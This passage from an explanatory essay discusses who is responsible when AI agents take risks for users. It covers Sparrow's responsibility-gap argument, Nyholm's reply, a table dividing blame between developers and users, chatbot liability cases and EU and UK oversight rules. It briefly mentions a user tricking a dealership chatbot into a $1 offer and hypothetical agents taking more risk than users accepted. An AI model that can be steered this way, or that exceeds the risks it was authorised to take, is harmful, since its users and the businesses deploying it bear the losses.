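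Developers should therefore be very careful about inferring users' attitudes to risk from routine approvals. Rejected plans and answers to check-ins are better evidence, because users are more likely to have thought about them. Developers can also limit how far an agent may move from its last confirmed calibration before it must ask the user whether the change is right.

### Responsibility gaps

Oversight also includes taking responsibility for what an agent does, but in 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that there may be no one who can. As Clatterbuck and colleagues present his argument, responsibility for an autonomous system's actions would have to lie with its developer, its user or the system itself. The developer often can't be responsible, because the system acts autonomously, outside the developer's control. The user lacks control for the same reason, and it makes no sense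 to hold a machine morally responsible. So an autonomous system can cause harm for which no one is responsible, which philosophers call a *responsibility gap*.

Sven Nyholm replied in 2018 that such a system often acts jointly with certain people. He imagines an adult who gets a child to help rob a bank. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. The adult started the robbery, directs it and understands that it is wrong, so the adult is responsible for it.

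Nyholm applies this to two car crashes in 2016. A Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck that its sensors hadn't detected. Assuming the person in the car had instructions to supervise it and was ready to take over, it could make sense to hold that person accountable. A self-driving Google car hit a bus that it had predicted would give way. Assuming the person inside was neither assigned nor able to supervise the car, and Google's engineers monitored and updated it, Google was at least partly responsible. Google accepted some responsibility.

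Sparrow seems to assume that people control a system only if they control each thing it does. On the dependence account of control, users and developers can control the policy behind an agent's decisions, and be responsible for it, without foreseeing each decision.

Nyholm's reply doesn't close every responsibility gap, however. The Uber crash shows that a company can name a supervisor without giving that person a realistic chance to intervene. A gap can also exist when people are responsible, but less so than the harm seems to warrant. Suppose an agent loses a user's savings because of a flaw that careful testing didn't reveal. The user chose the agent sensibly, and the developer followed good practice. Each may be slightly responsible, but together they may not seem responsible enough for such a serious loss. It may then be better to treat the loss as an accident and let insurance or liability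 rules settle who should pay, which they can do without finding anyone to blame.

### How each design shifts the blame

A proxy agent moves responsibility towards its user, because it is supposed to do what she would have done. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that if agents become very accurate, people may come to see them as true representatives, and developers might then be less liable for what the agents do. But developers would still bear moral responsibility for building tools that help people take harmful risks.

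The developer of an off-the-shelf tool sets its attitude to risk and is therefore responsible for it. The user shares responsibility if she made an informed choice. The following table shows a plausible way to divide responsibility for the user's own losses.

| What went wrong | Proxy agent | Off-the-shelf tool |
|---|---|---|
| The agent took a risk that suited the user and was unlucky | The user, whose attitude it followed | The user, if the developer had disclosed the risk |
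| The agent took more risk than it should have | The developer, unless the user gave misleading answers | The developer, because the tool didn't match its profile |
| The user misunderstood the setting | The developer, if the questions were unclear | The developer, if the label or record was misleading |
| An unannounced update made the agent bolder | The developer | The developer |

The division is similar for both designs, but the facts are much harder to establish for a proxy. Suppose Kate's agent loses $5,000 on a gamble she says she would never have taken, and the developer replies that the agent learned to take it from her past choices. To settle this, someone would have to reconstruct her attitude at the time, and her memory of it may have changed since the loss. With a tool, they could compare the gamble with the profile the developer published before Kate chose the tool. A developer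 of proxy agents can reduce the problem by keeping a dated copy of each user's calibration, recording the agent's reasons for large gambles, and giving the user access to both.

When other people bear the losses, the user can't accept the risk on their behalf, even if the agent closely matches her own attitude to risk. The developer is then accountable for allowing the agent to take such risks, and the user is accountable for the tasks she gave it.

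### Liability and oversight law

Courts have begun to decide who is liable for what AI systems tell people. A chatbot on Air Canada's website promised a customer a bereavement refund that the airline's policy didn't allow. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but a Canadian tribunal found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and was "responsible for all the information on its website". In another case described by Clatterbuck and colleagues, a user tricked a car dealership's chatbot into offering him a new Chevrolet for $1, and the dealership didn't have to honour the offer.

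Air Canada was in a similar position to the user of a proxy agent, since it let an AI system speak for it and then had to honor what the system had told a customer. A court might likewise hold a person to a contract that her agent accepts in her name. But the tribunal was judging a company's duty to a customer who relied on its website, and a consumer can't test an agent as an airline can. The ruling also doesn't settle whether a user could recover her loss from the agent's developer.

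In the European Union, the main human oversight duties don't apply yet. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. These duties were to apply to many systems from August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

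Even then, many of the agents discussed here will probably fall outside these rules. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes recruitment and credit scoring, but not booking a flight or a restaurant. Where Article 14 does apply, a long series of approval requests may not satisfy it, because a user who approves almost everything isn't overseeing the system effectively. Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, and to ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. This advice suits Anthropic's business but is also consistent with the results of its experiment.

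In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* for businesses whose agents deal with customers, for instance by answering queries, processing refunds or recommending products. A business is responsible if its agent breaks the law, and Osborne Clarke's *Consumer law* (2026) notes that the same rules apply whether customers deal with a person or an AI agent. The guidance isn't legally binding, but it shows what the regulator expects, which RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* summarises as clear disclosure, proper training and testing, continued monitoring and prompt correction of problems. Businesses that break consumer law can face fines of up to 10% of their annual global turnover, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026).

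This guidance would protect a customer whom a shop's agent misled about a refund, but it does not address an agent that she chose herself and that loses her money on a gamble. Until courts or legislators deal with such cases more fully, they may depend largely on general consumer law and the developer's terms of service. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend that developers state in advance what they will take responsibility for. They cite Google's promise to assume the legal risk of copyright claims against users of its Duet AI tool. A developer of investment agents could similarly promise to cover losses from gambles outside an agent's published profile, while the user accepted losses from gambles within it. A developer of proxy agents could make such a promise only after defining, for each user, which gambles were outside her calibration.
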